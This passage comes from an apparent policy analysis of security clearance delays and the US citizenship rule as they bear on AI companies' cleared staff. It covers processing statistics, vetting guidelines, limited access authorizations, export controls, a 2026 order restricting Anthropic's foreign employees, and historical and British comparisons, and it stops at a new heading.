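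Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases hides long delays. In the third quarter, Top Secret-level investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 percent of cases and 82 days for all of them. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days, give or take ten for rounding. Someone with a complicated case can expect the investigation alone to take about seven months.

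The two first-quarter rows can be used to compare contractors with the government-wide average, because they cover the same months and stages and use the same counting rule. The government-wide figures, 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The contractor figures, 227 and 156 days, come from ClearanceJobs. Contractors' employees therefore waited 22 days longer than average for Top Secret and 64 days longer for Secret.

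The 227-day average for the first quarter covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases, while the 243-day average covers all of them. The change therefore does not prove that contractors' clearances slowed down during 2026. Including the slowest 10 percent would raise the first-quarter average above 227 days, and possibly above 243. ClearanceJobs wrote that times were continuing to "tick up" but then warned against comparing the two numbers.

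The council's figures can also change after publication. It revised the second-quarter average for Top Secret-level investigations from 57 days to 90 without explaining why. The earlier report gave times "by the end of the quarter", so the 57-day average may cover only the last few weeks of the quarter. A supplement to the third-quarter report gives 60 and 40 days for investigations where the main report gives 67 and 49.

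Older figures are less reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 42 timeliness statistics from seven agencies for a single quarter of fiscal 2024. Its report *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. The sample was limited, so this is not an error rate for the whole government. But most of the errors came from one faulty method of calculation that affected 95 percent of all clearances, and much of the data reported between 2020 and 2024 understated how long the process took. According to Jones, the error led ODNI to conclude that the Pentagon had met a goal for contractors when it had not. Agencies told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward.

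### How well each cause is documented

The official stages show where a case is in the process, but not why it stays there. Some of the usual explanations are based on government figures, and others on what contractors tell officials at meetings. The causes they describe do not all affect AI companies equally.

| Cause of delay | Evidence | Worse for AI companies than for established contractors? |
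|---|---|---|
| Adjudication backlog | Official counts of cases and days | No |
| Finding a sponsor and getting a facility clearance | Written rules; the council's reports leave out the time it takes | Yes, for a company new to classified work |
| Foreign-ownership review | Contractors' accounts | Probably, for companies with foreign investors and customers |
| Scarce secure rooms | Contractors' accounts | Yes, for a company with no room of its own |
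| Foreign relatives, travel and finances | Written rules; no official count of days | Yes |
| Past drug use | Written rules; no official count of days | Unclear |
| Polygraphs | Trade press, without figures | No |
| Unfinished vetting computer system | Audits of cost and lateness, but not of days added per case | No |
| Agencies not accepting each other's decisions | Official figures inside the Department of War; contractors' accounts elsewhere | Less, because fewer of their staff arrive with a clearance |

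### Delays on the company's side

The 243 days do not include the time a company spends finding a sponsor and obtaining its facility clearance. An established defense contractor did this years ago, but an AI company with its first classified contract has to do it before most of its engineers can apply. DCSA is drafting a handbook to reduce the number of sponsorship packages it sends back, which suggests that many newcomers get them wrong.

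One obstacle is the form on which a company discloses its foreign interests. The revised version, released in 2025, includes a question about any agreements with foreign persons. Jane Dinkel, who represents contractors on NISPPAC, told the committee that the question was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial arrangements. An AI company that sells to businesses in dozens of countries could have thousands of such agreements. Companies must also report significant changes within 30 days, so one that often raises money from foreign investors may have to update the form repeatedly.

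Secure rooms can take longer than the clearances. Contractors told the committee that approval of a facility takes 12 to 18 months. In their slides, they blamed a backlog at a single accrediting organization and disagreements over protection against eavesdropping on signals from electronic equipment. The officials at the meeting did not publish an estimate of their own. If the contractors are right, and a company applied for a room and for its engineers' clearances on the same day, the engineers would be cleared months before they had anywhere to read SCI. Even instant clearances would not let them start sooner, unless the company could borrow a room.

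Approving the computers used for classified work seems to be less of a problem. DCSA reported taking an average of 64 days to assess and authorize a classified information system, against a limit of 90. That count starts only when the company has submitted a complete package.

### Relatives abroad, drugs and money

Adjudicators judge each applicant under the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in June 2017. Each guideline describes a concern and lists facts that could disqualify an applicant and facts that could outweigh them.

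A naturalized US citizen who works on model training might have parents in Shenzhen, visit them every year, and own a share of their apartment.

Under the guideline on foreign influence, adjudicators assess whether these ties create a heightened risk that someone could pressure, manipulate or exploit her. Having parents in China does not automatically disqualify her. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, how close she is to her relatives and what they do for a living. They also consider whether her loyalties in the United States are so deep and longstanding that she would resolve any conflict in favor of the United States. Her share of the apartment counts against her if it is large enough for someone to use as leverage, and matters less if it is a small part of what she owns.

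Someone has to establish all these facts before an adjudicator can weigh them. An investigator can interview her former roommate in San Francisco in an afternoon, but cannot easily question her parents' neighbors in Shenzhen or check a Chinese property register. She also has to list her trips on the form, and each may prompt further questions about whom she met.

This probably affects AI companies more than most contractors, given the estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Many of those researchers are not US citizens and face a different obstacle. Those who have become citizens can apply, but their cases are more likely than most to be among the slowest tenth.

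Standard Form 86 asks about illegal drug use in the previous seven years, but SEAD 4 sets no fixed period after which past use stops mattering. Adjudicators consider how recent and frequent the use was and whether it is likely to happen again. Applicants can help their case by signing a statement that they will not use drugs in future, or by staying away from the people they used them with.

California allows adults to buy marijuana for recreation, but federal law does not, and clearances follow federal rules. A federal statute forbids agencies to clear anyone who is currently an unlawful user of a controlled substance. An engineer who tried marijuana twice at college is unlikely to be denied a clearance for it if she discloses it. If she deliberately leaves it off the form, she adds a concern about her honesty, which may be harder to overcome than the drug use.

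The official figures do not separate AI staff from other applicants, so they cannot be used to test the common claim that drug use will keep AI researchers from getting clearances. The claim may be true of some people who would have to stop using drugs and do not want to.

The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure leaves out people who never apply because they expect trouble, and it includes people the government had already cleared. Still, it suggests that a foreign relative or an old drug habit is more likely to delay a clearance than to prevent one.

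Some agencies then add a polygraph. ClearanceJobs lists polygraph backlogs and scheduling among the reasons candidates wait longer than the averages suggest, but gives no figures.

### An unfinished computer system

The government has been replacing the computers that run background checks since 2016, after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people. The new system, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), was due in 2019, but the Pentagon now plans to finish development by the end of fiscal 2027. Czyz (2026), who directs GAO's work on defense management, told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems through fiscal 2024 and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

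GAO doubts the schedule because the program has not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, and has not analyzed the risks to its dates. The program's managers replied that their method of developing software works better without a fixed sequence of tasks. The program has already missed many deadlines, which may make that argument less persuasive.

The delays have held back Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform of personnel vetting that the government began in 2018. Officials planned to complete it by the end of fiscal 2026 but later moved the date to the end of fiscal 2028. In May 2025, GAO found that most of the reforms it reviewed were only partly in place. By January 2026, at least 46 percent of the milestones that depend on NBIS had slipped since the previous April.

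A better computer system could automate simple decisions and stop agencies from asking for the same fingerprints twice. GAO has measured how late NBIS is, but not how many days its absence adds to a case. Investigations got much faster during fiscal 2026 while NBIS was still unfinished, so the old computer systems cannot be the only cause of delay.

Mistakes on the application add little delay. The council reports that each rejected case takes an average of 12.5 days to fix, but agencies reject only 2.9 percent of cases, so the average across all applicants is less than half a day.

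### When another agency has already said yes

Within the Department of War, accepting someone who is already cleared took an average of one day for sixteen consecutive quarters, then two days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. A company that can hire a cleared engineer for a Pentagon contract therefore avoids nearly all of the 243 days.

No comparable figure exists for moves between departments. GAO reported in 2024 that ODNI lacked reliable data on how often agencies honored each other's clearances. ODNI is building a system to let intelligence agencies exchange vetting records, and all agencies are supposed to adopt the same new questionnaire. LaToya Coleman, who represents contractors, told NISPPAC that some intelligence agencies were not using the questionnaire. The ODNI official at the meeting replied that policy required them to use it, but did not know how long that would take.

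Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) adds another wait. Contractors complained that the process for nominating their staff for SCI had been stuck for over a year. The Department of the Air Force ran a pilot program that cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and, according to a Pentagon official, let contractors bill about $100 million more a year. The official promised to press the other military services to copy the program.

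This is one of the more encouraging results because the Air Force sped up the process without new computers or a new law. The same approach would help AI engineers who already hold a clearance and are waiting for access to a compartment.

### What faster investigations would save

Officials talk mostly about investigations, and DCSA hopes that AI will speed them up. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June that the agency planned to have AI make very small decisions and pass the results to a human. Three months later, contractors' Top Secret investigations still took 97 days on average, so any gain from AI had not yet reached most cases.

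Halving the 97-day investigation would shorten the 243-day process by only about 49 days, so the applicant would still wait more than six months.

| Change to a Top Secret case | Days saved | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the investigation | 48.5 | 194.5 |
| Halve adjudication | 63 | 180 |
| Adjudicate in 29 days, like the Department of Energy | 97 | 146 |
| Adjudicate in 15 days, the official goal | 111 | 132 |
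| Meet the goals for all three stages | 178 | 65 |

Deciding cases as quickly as the Department of Energy does would save as much time as abolishing the investigation. The table also overstates the benefit of faster investigations, because it assumes that adjudicators could keep up. Adjudicators could not keep up when DCSA cleared its investigation queue in late 2025. Without more of them, some of the 49 days would probably become a longer wait for adjudication.

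Hiring adjudicators is therefore the most direct remedy, although DCSA has not published an estimate of how many it would need. A software service called eVetting approves cases with no issues or only minor ones, and 39 of the 68 agencies meant to use it had adopted it by June 2026. A researcher with parents in Shenzhen would probably still need a human adjudicator, but she could get a decision sooner if the software handled enough of the simple cases.

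### Starting work before the final decision

An interim clearance saves more time for people whose early checks find no problems. It lasts up to a year unless the agency extends it.

Jones found no published figure for how long a contractor waits for an interim clearance. The Performance Accountability Council publishes times for preliminary determinations, which let people begin work while the investigation continues. These times averaged 24 days for Top Secret-level cases and 11 for Secret-level ones in the third quarter. But they cover federal employees as well as contractors and measure a separate decision, so an AI company should not promise a new engineer an interim clearance in 24 days. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* also warns that only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter, and that they did not all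 measure the time the same way.

A person with an interim Secret clearance can see most Secret information, but not nuclear weapons data, NATO information or the material that protects secure communications. Officials in charge of SCI and special access programs decide whether to accept an interim clearance, and the Pentagon's manual for special access programs calls for a final one. An engineer with an interim Secret clearance could therefore install a model on a Secret network, but perhaps not test whether it can help design a nuclear weapon.

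The government can also withdraw an interim clearance without a hearing or an appeal. The company can then lose a temporary facility clearance too, if that clearance depends on the holder as one of its officers and the company does not remove that person from the post.

The people whose cases take longest are also the least likely to receive an interim clearance, because the facts that slow the investigation may also raise doubts at the start. Interim clearances will therefore mostly speed up an AI company's simplest cases. That may be enough if any five engineers will do, but not if the company needs a specific person, such as the engineer who designed the training method.

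### Moving AI staff up the queue

A priority queue, like the expedited track that the Institute for Law & AI proposed for emergencies, would cut the time a file spends waiting but not the time someone spends working on it. The official figures do not separate the two. Most of the 126 days of adjudication may be waiting for a simple case in a long queue, but more of the time may go to gathering information when the applicant has foreign relatives.

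Moving AI specialists to the front of the queue would delay other applicants. If adjudicators decided 200 cases a day, for example, putting 1,000 specialists first would make everyone behind them wait five days longer. These numbers are invented, but the delay is probably tolerable when the priority group is small, and it grows in proportion to the group's size. If every industry that considered itself urgent got the same priority, AI specialists would wait about as long as they did before.

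DCSA already ranks cases by importance when it has to. During the fall 2025 government shutdown, DCSA told contractors in a *NISP Notification* that, for clearances they requested from November 3, a government contracting office would have to confirm that each named person was needed for work that could legally continue. A similar test could keep a priority queue for AI staff short. An official would have to name each engineer and explain why she was needed, so a company could not mark its whole research department as urgent.

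### Continuous vetting adds work as well as saving it

Continuous vetting has almost entirely replaced reinvestigating people every few years. Agencies scheduled 7,716 periodic reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and only 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. In principle, that leaves investigators more time for new applicants.

But the automated checks generate alerts that someone has to review. The number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, according to Czyz. In the spring of 2026, the number of open investigations into alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA's total inventory stopped falling partly because of this increase and partly because of a surge in requests from the military and other agencies. The inventory had dropped to 98,000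 cases in January, but by the end of June it was 121,000 according to the council's main report, or over 152,000 according to its supplement.

An open alert can also delay someone who is already cleared. Contractors told DCSA in September that an unresolved issue can stop an employee from moving to a new contract or special access program, and that they have no reliable estimate of how long it will take to resolve. At the Department of Homeland Security, the average time to resolve an alert ranged from about 15 days in one part of the department to 71 in another. An AI engineer who often travels abroad may well trigger more alerts than a colleague who does not.

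Continuous vetting could still speed up first clearances indirectly. If the government will learn of an arrest or a sudden debt soon after it happens, it can risk granting more interim clearances on incomplete information. Officials may not accept that risk for people with close relatives in China, since automated record checks in the United States reveal little about pressure on those relatives.

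### Clearances and the pace of model releases

Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between May 22, 2025 and February 5, 2026, an average of 86 days apart. At that pace, an engineer who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day a model came out would receive a decision shortly before its third successor came out. A secure room that took 12 to 18 months to approve would open four to six models later. If companies have sped up their releases since then, even more models would come out during these waits.

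The comparison overstates the problem for a company with a stable team. A clearance belongs to a person, so an engineer who waited eight months for one can work on every later version of a model while she stays eligible and still needs access. The delay hurts most when a company wins its first classified contract, replaces someone who leaves or discovers that it needs a specialist without a clearance for a new model. The rule against keeping a cache of cleared employees prevents the company from clearing spare staff in advance.

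If the government met its 75-day goal, a Top Secret clearance would take less time than the average interval between those releases. A case would still take 132 days if adjudicators met their 15-day goal, so initiation and investigations would have to speed up as well. The averages would also have to hold for people with foreign relatives, whose investigations alone may take far longer than 75 days.

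## Must cleared staff be US citizens?

Only US citizens can hold a clearance, so faster processing would not help an AI researcher from Canada or China. Executive Order 12968 requires citizenship as well as a personal history that shows loyalty to the United States and freedom from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM) requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may involve classified information.

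Both allow one narrow exception, the limited access authorization.

### What a limited access authorization allows

Suppose a Canadian engineer designed the part of a model that reads satellite images, and his company has a Secret contract to run the model for the military. Under the NISPOM, he can qualify for access only if the contract urgently needs his unusual skills and no US citizen who has a clearance, or could get one, is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request. Executive Order 12968 also requires that investigators be able to check the last ten years of his life. He may see information only up to the classification level that the United States has decided it can release to Canada.

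DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* sets out the paperwork. The company first needs either a disclosure official's written decision that the information can go to a Canadian or an export license approved by the State Department. The official in charge of the contract endorses a form, and the company submits its technology control plan. If DCSA approves, the engineer fills in the long clearance questionnaire and undergoes the level of investigation used for Top Secret, although he cannot see anything above Secret. If he has lived abroad in the past ten years, he may need separate forms for those countries.

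A non-citizen's authorization covers one program or project and ends with it. DCSA treats any access outside that scope as a compromise of classified information. The NISPOM also rules out temporary access for non-citizens, so they cannot start classified work before the authorization is granted.

Once a non-citizen starts work, a cleared US citizen must keep control of the classified material around that person. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025), a Defense Department inspection list, tells inspectors to check that non-citizens cannot move freely through areas where staff store or discuss classified information. It also limits their computer access to information that officials have specifically authorized.

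The NISPOM excludes several kinds of information altogether, including most of what AI companies need:

| Work at an AI company | Can a limited access authorization cover it? |
|---|---|
| Maintaining a model on a Secret network | Possibly, if officials can confine the engineer to data they have authorized for him |
| Maintaining a model on a Top Secret network | No, because the ceiling is Secret |
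| Testing a model against secret nuclear weapons data | No |
| Reading intelligence about foreign hackers | No |
| Handling classified communications security material | No |

The first row is less promising than it looks, because officials may struggle to restrict an engineer to approved files during repairs to a running system.

For a Chinese citizen, the limit on what the United States can release to her country matters more than the list of exclusions. The United States shares many secrets with Canada, but a disclosure official is very unlikely to approve releasing military secrets to China. The test depends on her current citizenship, so her fifteen years in California make no difference. The executive order lets an agency head make exceptions, but under the NISPOM, a contractor employee's authorization is not valid for information the government cannot release to that employee's country.

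Citizens of NATO countries can also get access through NATO. A German engineer, for example, can see NATO's classified information for a specific NATO contract if Germany certifies his clearance, but that would not help him with an American contract.

### Green cards, second passports and naturalization

The clearance system separates citizens from everyone else. Export controls group people differently:

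| Person | Security clearance | Export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen by birth | Can apply | No license needed for release inside the United States |
| Naturalized citizen | Can apply | Same |
| Citizen with a second nationality | Can apply | Same |
| Permanent resident (green card holder) | Limited access authorization only | Same |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Limited access authorization only | Same |
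| Worker on a temporary visa | Limited access authorization only | May need a license, depending on nationality and technology |

Neither a Chinese citizen with a green card nor a colleague who arrived last month on a work visa can get more than a limited access authorization for classified work, according to ClearanceJobs.

Naturalized citizens face the same standard as people born in the United States. They prove their citizenship with a naturalization certificate or a US passport, and Executive Order 12968 forbids discrimination by national origin in granting access. Adjudicators can still examine their foreign relatives and property, which may slow the decision.

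A second nationality does not disqualify anyone by itself. Under the adjudicative guidelines, a dual citizen can vote in the other country or use other rights of that nationality without automatically raising a concern. Hiding a foreign passport from security officials would raise a concern, and using it to enter the United States might too. Few naturalized Americans from China are legally dual citizens, because China's nationality law ends the citizenship of people who settle abroad and naturalize there.

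Becoming a citizen is the surest way to satisfy the rule, but it is slow. A permanent resident normally has to wait five years before applying, or three if married to a citizen. Getting the green card can take many years more for people born in India or China, because Congress caps each country's share. Congress also allows faster naturalization for up to five people a year who make an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence.

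### When a company can reserve a job for citizens

US law allows companies to hire only citizens for some jobs and forbids it for others, even though a company that wants cleared staff might find it simplest to hire only citizens for every job.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with more than three workers from rejecting certain people because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. Permanent residents lose the protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Workers on temporary visas don't have this protection, although other laws still protect them from discrimination based on national origin.

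An employer can restrict a job to US citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the attorney general finds the restriction essential for doing business with a government agency. An AI company can therefore advertise for a US citizen to maintain a model on a Top Secret network, but it probably cannot reserve its whole research department for citizens just because a few of its researchers do classified work.

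Export controls do not justify a citizens-only rule, because they let permanent residents and refugees see controlled technology without a license. SpaceX had said that export law limited whom it could hire, and in 2023 the Justice Department sued the company for allegedly refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum. The department moved to drop the case in February 2025, so the courts never decided whether SpaceX had broken the law.

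The same distinction could matter for the clearance requirement that the NSA was reportedly considering for cryptography research. If the government wrote it into a regulation or a contract, companies could legally reserve the work for citizens, but if the NSA only asked them to, a company that turned away a green card holder might be breaking the law.

### How many AI researchers does the rule exclude?

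No leading AI company publishes the number of non-citizens on its research staff. The companies could work it out, because every US employer must record on a standard form whether a new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone else with permission to work. Outsiders rely on studies of where researchers were born and educated, which don't measure citizenship.

According to Just Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share who were non-citizens may be lower, because the category includes people who immigrated as children and became citizens, as well as Americans who took a degree abroad.

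The other widely cited source is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. It uses papers at leading AI conferences and sorts researchers by where they earned their first degree. AI Frontiers draws on it for its estimate that nearly half of top-tier researchers, roughly the best 20 percent, are originally from China. Just Security puts the Chinese-educated share at 38 percent, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

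The two figures probably describe different groups. In the tracker's data for 2022, people with first degrees from China made up 47 percent of top-tier researchers worldwide and 38 percent of those at US institutions. Just Security attributes its 38 percent to conferences in 2024, which may be a mistake. The lower figure is the better guide for American companies, but it still overstates the share of researchers who are Chinese citizens, because some have since become US citizens.

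The difference between origin and citizenship can change the answer a great deal. Take an illustrative team of 100 in which 70 people are foreign-born or foreign-educated, and assume that the other 30 are all citizens. If a share *c* of the 70 are also citizens, the number who can apply for a clearance is 30 + 70*c*:

| Citizens among the 70 | People who can apply | People the rule excludes |
|---|---|---|
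| 30 percent (21 people) | 51 | 49 |
| 60 percent (42 people) | 72 | 28 |

The talent studies do not show which row is more accurate. If half of the 28 non-citizens in the second row had green cards, export controls would treat 14 as foreign persons, while the clearance rule would exclude all 28.

A company that needed any ten engineers could find them among 51 citizens. The citizenship rule causes more difficulty when only three people understand a particular training method and two of them are foreign. The company would then have to teach the method to someone else, or ask the two for help without showing them the classified part of the problem.

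### The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff

In June 2026 the US government briefly showed how a nationality rule could affect a frontier AI company. Officials had earlier considered a general rule. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that people had floated a ban on foreign nationals working on the most advanced models for that month's executive order on AI, but that it never reached a draft. The Information reported that industry objections had kept it out.

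On June 12, a few days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter about that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, according to a Bloomberg story published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

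The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States, so they lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped build. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models off for every customer.

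It is unclear which employees the order covered. Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national", which would ordinarily include green card holders. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), uses "foreign person", which in export law excludes green card holders. If the export-law definition applied, the order covered fewer employees than a clearance rule would.

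The order was reportedly a response to a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and not to any employee's conduct. Amazon had told officials about the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the Stanford security expert Alex Stamos said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis.

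The order's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person worldwide. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its published advice since 2009 had suggested that it was not. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

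The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees, or to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5, the less powerful version meant for the public, stayed in place for four more days, so Anthropic still needed a license to let its foreign engineers use it.

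On June 30, Lutnick withdrew all the controls, including those on releases to foreign persons inside the United States, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. The restrictions on the foreign staff had lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

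Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that the order would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a technology executive named Gloster warned that a blunt restriction could slow the repair of software flaws and push people into less visible workarounds. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that a similar rule for every company could make developing frontier models unprofitable, or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them.

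These were forecasts, and the controls ended before anyone could test them. Nobody has published a count of researchers who resigned or projects that were delayed. The episode is good evidence that a company can't quickly sort its users by nationality, but weaker evidence about how much research the United States would lose under a lasting ban.

The order also differed from a clearance requirement, under which citizens would be investigated. It let American employees keep using the models without any new check, and it gave foreign employees no way to show that they were trustworthy except through an individual license.

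### The Pentagon's arguments about foreign staff

The Pentagon has objected to foreign employees at Anthropic. The company sued the Department of War in March 2026 over its designation as a supply chain risk, which threatened to cut it off from defense business. In a declaration for the case, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic's many foreign employees, including Chinese nationals, increased the risk. He cited China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese citizens to support their country's intelligence work.

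The law is a reason for concern, but it applies equally to Chinese citizens at other AI companies, which the Pentagon had not designated. The Pentagon's security agency had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A facility clearance does not require every employee to be a citizen, so it doesn't prove that officials approved of the company's foreign staff, but it makes it harder to argue that their presence alone made the company unsafe.

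In that order, issued on August 27, the judge ruled the designation unlawful. She wrote that the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government could still rely on was a lack of "trust", which the government linked to the company's public criticism. The ruling was about retaliation and procedure, and it did not establish whether foreign employees can safely work on military AI.

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers had no direct access, so they gave instructions to cleared Americans, known as digital escorts. Some escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether an instruction was harmful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems, and Microsoft stopped using teams in China for this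 work.

The escorts show the danger of getting around the citizenship rule by having an uncleared foreign expert guide a cleared citizen through a repair. If an AI company does this, the citizen must understand the repair well enough to refuse a bad instruction, which a good engineer could do but a cleared guard following a script could not.

### Allegiance, relatives and records

Supporters of the rule first argue that citizenship establishes allegiance. Naturalized citizens have sworn to give up loyalty to other states. A determined spy could swear the oath falsely, but it settles which government an honest person has promised to serve. A Chinese citizen in San Francisco also still has legal duties to Beijing, which naturalization would normally end.

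They also worry about coercion. Chinese officials could threaten a researcher's parents in Shenzhen, or refuse to renew her passport unless she cooperated. US citizenship would free her from needing that passport, but it wouldn't protect her parents.

A third argument for requiring citizenship is that investigators can check American schools, employers, courts and banks much more easily than Chinese ones. But citizenship is a poor guide to where someone has lived. A Chinese researcher who came to Boston at 18 and is now 32 has fourteen years of American records. An American who spent the past decade in Shanghai may have almost none, but can still apply for a clearance.

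The citizenship rule is at least easy to administer. An agency can check a passport in a minute, but it might need months to decide whether a foreign researcher's ties to the United States outweigh her ties elsewhere. Adjudicators already have a backlog, so officials have a practical reason to keep the harder cases out of the queue.

Opponents of a citizenship requirement point out that many of the most damaging spies were citizens. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were both born in the United States, held high clearances and sold secrets to Moscow for years. Their cases prove that citizenship is not enough, but not that requiring it is useless, because nearly everyone with a clearance is a citizen and so nearly every spy with a clearance will be one too. A fair test would compare the rates of spying among cleared citizens and cleared non-citizens, but the United States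 has cleared too few non-citizens to measure their rate.

Cases outside the clearance system also leave the question open. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China. Ding had access to them as an ordinary employee, so the citizenship rule for clearances did not apply. Supporters of the rule can cite the case as an example of what a foreign employee might do with classified information, while opponents can reply that closer monitoring might have caught Ding sooner without excluding thousands of honest colleagues.

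### Foreign scientists in the Manhattan Project

The United States built its first atomic bombs with the help of people who could not get a clearance under today's citizenship rule. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. The government had classed him as an enemy alien until that October, and he became a US citizen in July 1944.

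Other famous émigrés would have met a citizenship requirement. Hans Bethe, from Germany, and Edward Teller, from Hungary, both became US citizens in 1941, before the Los Alamos laboratory opened. Counting foreign-born scientists therefore exaggerates how many a citizenship requirement would have kept out.

Officials worried about foreigners on the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the government to intern the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start American work on the atomic bomb. The secretary of war refused, and Szilard stayed with the project and became a US citizen in 1943.

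The government was wrong to trust Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and began passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. He became a British subject in 1942. British security officials knew that the German police had once called him a communist, but they gave the claim little weight, partly because it came from the Nazi government. Fuchs crossed the Atlantic with a British team in late 1943, and Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the scientists. At Los Alamos, Fuchs learned how the plutonium bomb worked and gave the Soviets a detailed description. He confessed in 1950.

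A rule that admitted only US citizens would have stopped Fuchs. It would also have kept out the rest of the British team and, until they naturalized, Fermi and Szilard. Besides Fuchs, historians have identified three Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, all of them American by birth. Hall gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb independently of Fuchs, so excluding every foreigner would have reduced the leak but not stopped it.

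Fuchs had already changed his citizenship, and it made no difference to his spying. A better British investigation or a new American one might have caught him. The case therefore supports careful vetting of foreign-born staff at least as well as it supports a citizenship rule. But the United States today has reason to fear that its investigators would miss a similar spy, particularly if the evidence is in a country that will not share it.

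### Britain's residence test

Britain puts more weight on where an applicant has lived. Its vetting service normally expects three years of residence in the United Kingdom for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. The Security Check allows regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting to Top Secret. These periods of residence are guidelines, and officials can sometimes accept a shorter stay if they can check the person's history in another way.

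A Chinese researcher who had lived in London for six years could apply for a UK Security Check if her job needed one, though officials could still refuse her because of her foreign ties. If she had spent those six years in San Francisco instead, she could not apply for a US Secret clearance. A British citizen who had just spent five years in Singapore might have more trouble getting a Security Check than she would, whereas an American returning from Singapore would face no fixed residence rule.

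Britain still restricts some work and information by nationality. It reserves some government posts for British nationals, its intelligence agencies recruit only British citizens, and officials can mark documents "UK Eyes Only". Secrets from the United States may carry American limits on who can read them. A foreign researcher with a Security Check may still be barred from seeing the most useful intelligence.

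Britain, a close American ally, vets some non-citizens for Secret work. It does not publish figures on leaks by nationality, so its example does not show whether this is as safe as clearing only citizens. Its vetting service also assesses far fewer people than DCSA does.

The president could bring the United States closer to the British approach by amending Executive Order 12968 and having agencies revise the NISPOM to match. A cautious amendment might let citizens of close allies whose last ten years can be checked see intelligence about hackers, which the limited access authorization now excludes, so that the Canadian engineer could read a warning about an attack on his own model.

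It would not help Chinese citizens, who probably make up a large share of the researchers the current rule excludes. To include them, the government would have to stop limiting a person's access to information it would release to her country. It would also have to decide whether her record in the United States was reason enough to trust her despite the Chinese government's legal claim on her and its power over her family.

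## Does a small cleared group leave enough people informed?

Slow processing and the citizenship rule matter much less to a company that needs only a few cleared people, because it can pick staff who are easy to clear. But its uncleared staff then have to protect systems, repair models and plan work without knowing what their cleared colleagues know.

### A warning the engineers may not hear

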